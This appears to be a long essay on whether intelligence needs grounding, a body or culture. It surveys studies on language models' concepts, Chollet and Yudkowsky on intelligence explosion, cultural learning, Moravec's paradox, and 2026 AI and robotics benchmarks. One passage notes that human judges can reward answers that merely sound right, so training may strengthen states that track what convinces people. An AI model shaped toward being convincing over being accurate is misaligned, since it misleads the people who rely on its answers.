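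The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière gave a more direct reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which first appeared in 2023. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to sensation and movement, links between words, and shared understanding between speakers. In their view, Harnad's problem concerns only the link between an internal state and the thing it is about. For that link to exist, the state must carry information about the thing, and doing so must be its function. Tree rings carry information about past weather, but that isn't their function, since trees don't form them to record it. A smoke alarm meets both requirements, because smoke sets it off and its makers designed it for that purpose.

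A language model can meet the first requirement indirectly. What people write about Paris depends partly on what the city is like, so the patterns in their writing carry information about it, and training transfers some of this information to the model's internal states. Whether the model meets the second requirement depends on its training. Developers often train a pretrained model further on people's judgements of its answers. When those people prefer accurate answers, this training strengthens internal states because they track the facts, so tracking the facts becomes their function. Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pretraining alone may achieve this in some limited areas. They conclude that a system's states can be about the world without a body or a camera, and that having these isn't enough to make them so.

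The weak point is the judging, because judges can reward an answer that merely sounds right, and training then strengthens states that track what people find convincing. This is a reason for better judges, and a robot rewarded for pleasing its makers would have the same problem. The model's connection to Paris may depend on people who have been there, just as most people's connection to Napoleon depends on others who knew him. Ma and Narayanan (2026) also separate grounding from embodiment in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, though they think an intelligent system has to interact with some environment, which can be digital.

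### What language models recover of human concepts

Philosophers can disagree about whether a model's words have meaning while agreeing about which human judgements it can reproduce. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* recommends looking for measurable differences between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded models. If there are none, we have little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand.

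Qihui Xu and colleagues made a large comparison of this kind in 2025, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They used existing data in which people had rated about 4,400 words for how pleasant or exciting each one was, and how much they experienced it through senses such as sight, hearing or smell and through actions with body parts such as the hand, mouth or foot. Xu and colleagues asked language models the same questions.

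The models' ratings were most like people's for features such as emotion, which involve neither sensing nor moving. They were less similar for the senses and least similar for movement. A model's ratings might therefore closely match ours on how pleasant flowers are, but match much less on how we experience them through the nose or the hands.

Models trained on images as well as text were more like people on features related to vision, as we would expect if sensory data supply something that text leaves out. But these newer models, GPT-4 and Gemini, differed from the older text-only ones in other ways too, so images may not account for the whole improvement. The improvement was also mainly in visual features, so pictures don't seem to be a general substitute for having a body.

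The questions were strange to ask a language model. A person rating how much she experiences "kick" through her foot can draw on her own experience, but the model has to predict what people would say. A low score might mean that the model has learned little about kicking, or that it can't turn what it has learned into a number on an unfamiliar scale.

A later result suggests that the second problem is part of the explanation. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and colleagues recently trained models further on human ratings for some of the words, which substantially improved their performance. If a few ratings help a model with words it was not shown, it must already have learned much of what distinguishes those words from text. But the improvement depended on ratings from people with bodies, so text alone had not been enough.

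In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see language models as a powerful tool for separating what language contributes to our concepts from what the senses contribute. But the models can't separate the two completely, because their training text already reflects its writers' physical experience.

### Learning words from one child's camera

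Images on the internet are also unlike what a child sees, since people take most of them to show something clearly. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a camera that one boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours, contained some 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, most of them spoken to him.

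Their model had one network for images and another for words. It learned to give similar internal codes to a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and different codes to those that did not. If someone often says "ball" when a ball is in view, the code for the word gradually moves closer to the codes for pictures of balls. The researchers built in no knowledge of grammar or of the kinds of things words tend to name.

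To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the boy's recordings, only one of which showed the object the word named. It chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they trained it with the frames and utterances mismatched, it did little better than guessing, so the model had learned from which words and objects occurred together. CLIP, an OpenAI model, scored only about five percentage points higher, though it had trained on 400 million captioned images, more than ten thousand times the number of utterances in the boy's recordings.

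The model did worse on clean photographs of objects it had never seen, choosing correctly about 35% of the time, again compared with 25% for guessing. It had also learned only a small vocabulary for visible things, far short of what a two-year-old knows about language.

The experiment shows that a learner can connect some words to things with little data and no special preparation for language. It is weaker evidence that a learner can do without a body, because the model benefited from the boy's movements even though it did not move itself. He crawled towards things, turned his head and picked up toys, and the adults talked about what he was doing, so his movements determined the pictures and, to some extent, the words in the data. Comparing his recordings with those from a camera fixed to the wall of the same room could show how much his movements contributed.

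### What language carries well and what it carries badly

Blind people and language models both show that language can convey a great deal about things the learner has never perceived, but they differ in what they learn best. Blind people are good at learning reasons and poor at learning arbitrary facts, such as the colours of particular animals. GPT-4 gets even obscure facts of this kind right. Hauptman and colleagues report that it gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. It was trained on vastly more language than any person could hear, so even rarely mentioned facts came up often enough for it to learn them. Smaller models are less reliable. Some give green as the colour of bananas, probably because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual.

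Hauptman and colleagues also gave GPT-4 their task about colourful objects. Its estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people, below the 0.59 between the two human groups. When the researchers compared only the two objects in each pair, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60), but its agreement with sighted people (0.23) was too weak to distinguish from chance. We might expect this pattern if learners without sight have to rely on similar clues, though 30 pairs are too few to be sure. Some of GPT-4's answers were also very different from people's. For example, it gave a roll of scrapbooking tape many more colours, relative to the other objects, than people did.

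Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that learned from images. The version in the colour task accepted only text, but its developers may still have trained it on images, so its success doesn't clearly show what a model can learn from text alone. The model's explanations aren't reliable evidence of how it was trained either. Its explanation for an answer about instruction manuals referred to most of the ones it had "seen".

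Small differences of degree seem harder to learn from language. Kim, Elli and Bedny observe that lions and elephants are both called "large" and cherries and raspberries are both called "red", but someone who looks at them can see exactly how they differ. This would explain why blind people agree with sighted people that elephants are larger than cows, but not that bears are larger than cows. Machines could overcome this limit, because text also contains measurements, and a model that has read the weights of bears and cows can compare them.

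Movement is the other area that language seems to convey poorly, at least by Xu and colleagues' measure. But people born without arms can recognise arm actions very well, although they did worse with the moving dots. A learner who has never made a movement can therefore still learn a lot about it by watching, and engineers may be able to use video to teach a system some of what language misses, without giving it a body. Recognising that someone is playing the violin is much easier than playing it, however. All of these studies measured what people and models know about actions, and none tested whether that knowledge would help anyone perform one.

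## How much of intelligence lies in society and culture

People born blind learn about colour largely from people who can see it. Some researchers think that people learn nearly all human abilities from others in this way, and that very little comes from the individual brain. If they are right, and engineers built a perfect copy of a newborn's brain, the copy would still lack most of what makes an adult intelligent.

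### Chollet's case against the brain in a jar

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made this argument in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass us. Chollet thought the idea rested on a misunderstanding of intelligence, so his argument also bears on the more modest aim of matching human intelligence.

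Chollet began with the claim that intelligence is always tied to a situation. Human intelligence is specialized for human problems, just as an octopus's is for the life of an octopus. The human brain has built-in assumptions about hands that grasp and eyes that move, so he doubted a newborn's brain would survive long in an octopus's body. The brain also needs an upbringing. Chollet cited feral children, who grow up without human company and, by his account, can't acquire language when they return to human society.

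He then argued that people aren't held back by their brains. If they were, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that no one else can, and mostly they don't. In *François Chollet*, a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described Einstein as a genius who met a big problem at the right time and might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. Civilisation solves the large problems, and much of our intelligence lies outside us in notes, books, computers, institutions and other people.

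Chollet concluded that a better brain alone would help little, because improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck. His example was science, where staff and funding have grown exponentially but, in his view, important discoveries come no faster than they did a century ago.

Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend the first step philosophically in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and compare it with a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. The three together can light a bulb, but no two of them can. They argue that the ability to perform a task likewise belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include other people, language and tools. They also infer that we can't rank different agents on a single scale of intelligence.

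That inference seems too strong. A brain may be useless without its surroundings, but differences between brains may still matter a great deal when the surroundings stay the same. In the same way, a battery needs a circuit to light a bulb, but we can put two batteries into the same circuit, one after the other, and see which gives the brighter light.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared humans with chimpanzees in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chimpanzees also have bodies, surroundings and companions, yet even the cleverest don't build rockets. He argued that if depending on a wider system meant a better brain could gain little, humans shouldn't be able to do much more than chimpanzees.

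He also defended the idea of general intelligence. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those possible problems contain no pattern, and the real world contains many. Yudkowsky's example is predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts without an opinion and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of

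(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. A fixed method that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can learn the others too. A person is even more general, because she would notice if heads and tails alternated, while Laplace's rule would keep predicting about one half. One method can therefore be more general than another in our world, even if none is best in every conceivable world.

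Yudkowsky thought feral children were weaker evidence than Chollet supposed. Children have almost always grown up among people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without them. We can't infer from the brain's need for company how much information that company supplies, or whether engineers could supply it in another way. The cases are also few and badly documented, and some of the children may have had disabilities before they were abandoned.

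The achievements of clever people are no better a guide, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (0.5^10), so natural selection could rarely favour the combination. Yudkowsky inferred that geniuses can't have much mental machinery that other people lack, and that a very different kind of brain might do far more than any genius.

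His examples came from games. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days without studying human games and surpassed everything people had learned about it. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, with advice from four strong players. But neither example shows what a brain can do without a culture. Kasparov had studied the work of generations of players. AlphaGo Zero had exact rules, so it could learn by playing against itself, which is not possible in a field like medicine.

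The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar weakness, because the gap in achievements comes from brains and accumulated culture together. People had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket. But a chimpanzee can't close the gap by joining our culture. In the early 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised an infant chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months, and she never learned to speak. Speech may be an unfair test of an ape, but apes taught to use signs or symbols have also fallen far short of a child's language.

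Chollet is right that human brains need an upbringing and that civilisation solves problems no individual could. But his conclusion that a better brain would gain little doesn't follow, because a brain that can absorb a culture gains a great deal that a chimpanzee's brain can't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but thought that simulating a larger and faster population of even average people would speed up scientific discovery.

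The bottlenecks are real too, but they may only slow progress. Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might make their field progress only 50 times faster. None of this prevents machines from matching an individual person. Chollet himself wrote that civilisation might eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than a single human brain. He denied only that such a brain could design a better one by itself.

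### What toddlers can do that apes can't

Humans may be better than apes at everything, or mainly at learning from one another. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested the second possibility, called the cultural intelligence hypothesis, on young children and apes. The hypothesis predicts that children who haven't started school will handle objects about as well as apes but be far better at dealing with people. If human brains were better all round, the children should lead by the same amount in both.

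The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres and had grown up in close contact with people. In the physical tasks, the children and apes had to keep track of a hidden reward, compare quantities or choose a suitable tool. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution they had just seen, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

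| Tasks | Children correct | Chimpanzees correct | Orangutans correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

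The results match the prediction well, although the overall social score depends heavily on one task, learning from a demonstration. The score is the average of three groups of social tasks, so this one task accounts for about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees, even though each participant had only three trials at it. Learning from a demonstration is also the skill that matters most for acquiring a culture.

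Although the overall physical scores were equal, chimpanzees and children did better on different tasks. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward, succeeding 74% of the time compared with the children's 23%. Children were better at judging in advance which tool would work and at inferring from a noise where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctively human talent may be for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

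Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead, so a more general human advantage might have appeared later. The children had also been talking for about a year and may have benefited from the culture whose effects the researchers wanted to exclude. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an unusual ability to learn from others appears early in human life. That ability is a feature of the human brain, so the result supports both Yudkowsky's emphasis on better brains and Chollet's emphasis on culture.

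### Knowledge that nobody worked out alone

Learning from others is valuable because they may know things that even a clever person couldn't discover in time. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives several examples in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers later learned to gather and grind it themselves. They ate large amounts of it, but grew steadily weaker and died.

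Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha ground it with plenty of water, heated the cakes in ash, and used mussel shells to eat it as a thin paste, all of which may have reduced the enzyme's effect. The explorers copied only the obvious part of the process, and vitamin B1 deficiency probably contributed to their deaths. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha. The explorers had the same kind of brain and body as the local people and were in the same place, so what they lacked was knowledge.

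Nobody in 1861 knew about vitamins, so the Yandruwandha can't have designed the recipe by reasoning about them. Henrich thinks such procedures accumulate because people copy successful neighbours closely, including steps whose purpose they don't know. Occasionally someone changes a step by accident or as an experiment, and others copy the changes that seem to work.

Dropping an unexplained step can be dangerous. Bitter cassava, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, contains substances that release cyanide. Boiling removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, but without days of further processing the root can poison people slowly over years. Someone who skipped the extra work because it seemed unnecessary would notice nothing wrong until much later.

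Maxime Derex and colleagues showed in 2019 that a design can improve without anyone understanding it better. They gave people a wheel that rolled down a track, with weights that could slide along its spokes. Each person had five attempts to make it faster, then passed their last two arrangements of the weights, with the results, to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels became faster along the chain, but people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the start.

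Cultural knowledge is therefore partly a store of results from earlier people's trials. Repeating those trials would take a lot of computation. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived, and if each brain had performed the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra estimated for growing up, together they would have performed about 10^35. That is a millionth of her figure for evolution, but 200 million times the computation of the largest known training run. This estimate is crude, and most of that thinking added nothing to cultural knowledge. But engineers who wanted a machine to build up human culture from nothing would need a far more efficient method than humanity's.

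### Reasoning learned with others

Culture may supply ways of thinking as well as facts and recipes. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a child's higher mental abilities appear twice, first between people and then within the child. In his example of pointing, a baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and an adult hands it over. The baby gradually learns that the movement affects people and starts using it to point.

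Vygotsky thought deliberate reasoning develops in much the same way. A father helping his daughter with a jigsaw might ask which pieces have a straight edge. Later she asks herself this aloud, and eventually silently. Vygotsky found that children talked to themselves more when he made a task harder, which suggests talking helped them work it out.

Vygotsky's claim can't be true of all reasoning, since the chimpanzees solved many of Herrmann and colleagues' physical tasks without anyone talking them through the steps. It is more plausible for planning in words or checking an argument. Even there, the claim is about how people acquire these habits, and a machine might acquire them from written arguments or by trial and error.

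In 1998, Clark and Chalmers proposed that some thinking takes place partly outside the head. They imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. His friend Inga remembers the address and goes there too. We say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because it does for him what Inga's memory does for her. He always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what he has written in it.

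Adams and Aizawa's objection to coupling applies here too, since using a notebook constantly doesn't prove that it is part of the mind. Whichever side is right, the example matters for deciding what counts as human-level intelligence. A mathematician with paper, a library and colleagues can do much more than the same mathematician in an empty room. If we compare the mathematician who has these resources with a program that has no files or search engine, we are testing the equipment as well as the intelligence. Engineers can reproduce Otto's notebook more easily than most parts of human thinking, because a program can write to a file and read it later.

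### Whether language models take part in culture

A language model draws heavily on human culture. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a large model is a new way for people to use information from other people, like writing or print, and that calling it an intelligent agent is a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly using the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the people who rated the model's answers during training.

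They also compare models with markets. A price compresses many facts about production into one number, which buyers can use without knowing those facts. A language model similarly compresses a vast body of text into a form people can query and rearrange, losing some detail. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between minds, and describes language models as a new form of information retrieval. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi add that statistical models become more accurate in common situations by becoming less accurate in rare ones, which makes them unreliable when something is new.

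Farrell and colleagues contrast this with people, who observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. There is nothing worth passing on unless somebody innovates. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle do these things too, but in 2025 they thought all such systems were still very far from doing so.

Their description explains very well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show that a model can only pass knowledge on. A teacher mostly passes on other people's ideas and may still have some of her own. To find out whether machines can contribute to culture, we have to check whether they produce anything new that others use.

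There is now some evidence that AI systems can add to human knowledge. AlphaEvolve has helped mathematicians establish new results, although people chose the problems and decided how to score the solutions. Evidence from Go suggests that people can learn from a machine's discoveries. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They found that after programs surpassed human players, the professionals made markedly better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before. But those programs learned by playing Go, so this is weak evidence about models that learn mainly from text.

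*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) agrees with Chollet that intelligence is social, but disagrees with him about an intelligence explosion, which it claims has already begun. Its examples include people working with AI, groups of AI agents working together, and a "society of thought" inside each reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers.

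In the last example, a team including James Evans, another of Farrell's co-authors, found that reasoning models' written working contains more questions, objections and changes of view than that of ordinary chatbots. This conversational style also became more common when the team rewarded a model only for correct answers. The result resembles Vygotsky's account of reasoning as conversation turned inward, although he was describing how children develop. It doesn't show that several minds are at work, and the model could have learned the pattern from the many human arguments in its training data.

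Models can also learn from one another. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. This is a kind of teaching, but with a single teacher and lessons selected by people. Copying without selection or fresh material can make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, rare information disappears first and the text eventually becomes nonsense. Human culture also needs people to test what they copy, or at least to notice bad results, such as illness from poorly prepared cassava.

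AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks, now have places to exchange ideas with less supervision. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in January 2026, and a separate archive for their papers. The archive's most popular paper compares agents' minds to rain rather than a river, because each new instance starts without memories of earlier ones' experiences. Agents could overcome this by leaving written records, much as people do for those born after them. But *Autoreflection* warns that some of the authors may be humans pretending to be agents. Popularity on such a site is also weak evidence of a growing culture, unless later agents can use what earlier ones wrote to do something they couldn't do before.

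## Abstract and physical skill in current AI systems

AI agents are better suited to exchanging ideas in writing than to doing housework. Current systems can solve research-level mathematics problems, but robots often fail to make a bed. Hans Moravec described an earlier form of this contrast in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and attributed it to evolution.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Arithmetic is an extreme case. By 1873, William Shanks had spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989, a new computer calculated more than a billion digits within a few months.

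Moravec explained the difference between the two kinds of skill by their age. In a passage quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, and that we are so good at seeing and moving that we don't notice how difficult they are. He guessed that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old and called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He thought reasoning feels hard only because we haven't mastered it yet.

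Worden's limit on natural selection, about one bit per generation, fits this account. At that rate, selection could have added only about 500 bytes to the brain's design in 100,000 years, or about 4,000 human generations. But a small addition may be useless without the rest of the brain. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* raises the possibility that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities.

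Moravec accepted part of this, since he thought reasoning worked only because older, unconscious knowledge supported it. In *Ripples and Puddles*, published by Edge, he described programs that proved theorems like a novice logician in 1956 and beat the top chess player in 1997, but he judged them shallow. He thought even Cyc, a project to write down common sense for computers, would lack any visual or tactile understanding.

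Moravec's claim has also changed as people repeated it. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* separates the original idea, roughly that reasoning needs little computation while perception and movement need a great deal, from the modern version, that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers and vice versa. The original idea now looks wrong for open-ended reasoning, since the largest known training run produced a language model. Early logic programs needed little computation because people had already reduced each problem to a few symbols.

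### Whether researchers chose the pattern

The modern version of Moravec's paradox may result from which tasks researchers find interesting. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has tested it by sampling all tasks and measuring how hard each is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, but solving them attracts little attention. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered script, and few researchers spend long on them. If we ignore both groups, the remaining tasks must be easy for one and hard for the other, which is the pattern the paradox describes.

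This is a good objection to using the paradox as a general rule. But it doesn't explain the particular gap that interested Moravec, because people worked hard for decades to build robots that could handle objects.

The essay's other example is stronger evidence against the paradox. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning made the task much easier in about 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but had to wait for fast enough chips. A skill can therefore seem inherently difficult when engineers lack only the hardware or data to train a system to do it.

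### What systems without bodies can do

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

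Those problems had known answers, but research also involves questions that nobody has answered. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many included proofs that a computer can verify step by step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must learn the controls and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026.

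In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. Like Otto's notebook, the harness affects performance, but both scores are far above any system's score in March.

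The research group METR estimates the length of software task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in March it corrected a modelling choice that had raised recent results by up to 20%. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails about half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person.

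These results have made some earlier predictions outdated. Medlock thought AI working only with abstract symbols would lack human adaptability, but a program without a body can now work out the rules of many games it has never seen. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that artificial systems were very far from observing a changing world and revising their beliefs about it. ARC-AGI-3 requires a simple form of this, although its worlds are tiny and the player doesn't have to invent lasting goals.

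A computer can check attempts at mathematics, games and programming. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that AI may progress more slowly in law and medicine, because there is no quick and accurate way to judge a million legal arguments and because medical knowledge is limited.

A small study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), supports this caution. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. None of these tests involves handling objects, so they provide no evidence about Moravec's main example.

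### Where robots stand

Robots have become much better at navigation. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February survey for Epoch AI, identifies it as their most mature ability, with robots already delivering food and inspecting underwater cables. Navigation requires less precision than grasping, since an error of ten centimetres can be harmless when a robot crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

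Robots that handle objects do best where people can arrange the surroundings for them. Rivière and Denain report that warehouse robots pick up varied items with over 99% reliability, but that no robot could assemble flat-pack furniture or cook a simple meal from preparation to serving. In most demonstrations, the robot worked in the same place where it had trained, often at a third to a tenth of human speed. Much of the evidence came from robotics companies' own demonstrations.

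Laundry was one of the few household tasks where robots had succeeded in unfamiliar homes. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* reports that people still did it better in 2025. In July 2026, the start-up Sunday published much stronger results. Its *ACT-2 Preview* reports that its wheeled robot, Memo, successfully folded and stacked garments in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) in homes where it had never trained.

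The test covered shirts, trousers and similar clothes of many sizes, but excluded socks and underwear. Sunday's annotators graded every attempt, and a second annotator checked each grade. Memo took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. Sunday reports a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, calculated as if the attempts were independent. But attempts in the same home share a bed, a room and often a pile of clothes, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

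In September, Figure tested its humanoid robot on three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels with their corners within an inch of each other, or make a bed. Under the rules described in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), it had to finish the whole task within a time limit, and any safety intervention counted as a failure. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Alexander Levi in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

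Figure's score is much lower than Sunday's, but the companies counted success differently. If a robot put away each of 14 toys with 96% reliability, it would clear the whole room only 56% of the time (0.96^14). At 99.1% per garment, Memo would fold 14 garments without a failure about 88% of the time. Both companies reported their own results, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure's have had no independent peer review.

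Both companies had also trained their robots on these chores elsewhere, so the robots faced new homes and objects but not new tasks. Academic tests suggest that new tasks are much harder. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, closed a jar 87% of the time after training on that task, but averaged only 24% across tasks it had not seen. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), models trained on 300 simulated household tasks also did worse on combinations of steps they had not trained on, though some occasionally succeeded.

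Even small changes in conditions can lower a robot's success rate. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a test with real robots, an older method called ACT (not Sunday's ACT-2) succeeded in 18% of trials under familiar conditions and 8% under unfamiliar ones. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), robot models usually perform better with new lighting or backgrounds than with a moved camera or different starting positions.

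| Test | What was unfamiliar | Success | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo folding laundry | Homes and garments | 99.1% of 785 attempts | Sunday |
| Figure's robot doing three chores | Homes and objects | 56% of 420 trials | Figure |
| π0.5 on varied tasks | The tasks themselves | 24% on average | *Embodied Interpretability* |

A household robot needs to do well on all three kinds of test. Figure itself cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure's competitor 1X lets owners of its home robot schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks.

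### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose early robots worked without a central model of the world, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data to train humanoid robots. In September 2025, Figure announced *Project Go-Big*, a plan to train its humanoids on a huge collection of first-person videos. Within days, Brooks replied in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots can't learn to use their hands well from video alone, because video leaves out touch and force.

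In an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled with them and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and other sensors detect the stretch and tension of the muscles.

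Brooks argues that learning from large amounts of data has worked well for speech, pictures and text because engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech programs receive sound divided into short pieces and frequency bands by methods that telephone engineers developed to compress calls while keeping them understandable. Vision programs receive pixels in their original arrangement, and many use convolutional networks. Writing had already turned language into symbols. But people have never had a technology for recording, sending and replaying touch, so nobody knows which parts of it a learning system needs.

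Brooks also thinks the robots learn the wrong kind of thing. Most learn which movement to make in response to their current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan, such as taking out a match and then turning it the right way round, and to use touch to adjust each step. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

The match experiment shows that touch matters a great deal to someone who has always had it. It is weaker evidence about a learner that has never had touch, because the woman had no time to practise with numb fingers. She eventually lit the match, though she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand. A robot might do better than she did by looking more closely or moving more precisely.

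The 2026 results don't refute Brooks. He had already agreed with his colleague Benjie Holson that towels and T-shirts are unusually easy to handle without a sense of touch, because a robot can see its grip and only needs to be precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres. Holson proposed harder tests that an eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, or wiping peanut butter off one's own hand.

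Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence, which develops π0.5, averaged about 52% on the challenges it attempted from Holson's list. Its robot turned a key in a lock, which Holson had called extremely hard without force sensing. These results count against the strongest reading of Brooks's claim, that such skills are impossible without touch. But they do little to show that robots can acquire such skills generally, because the company collected up to nine hours of training data for most of these tasks and did not show the robot opening any other lock.

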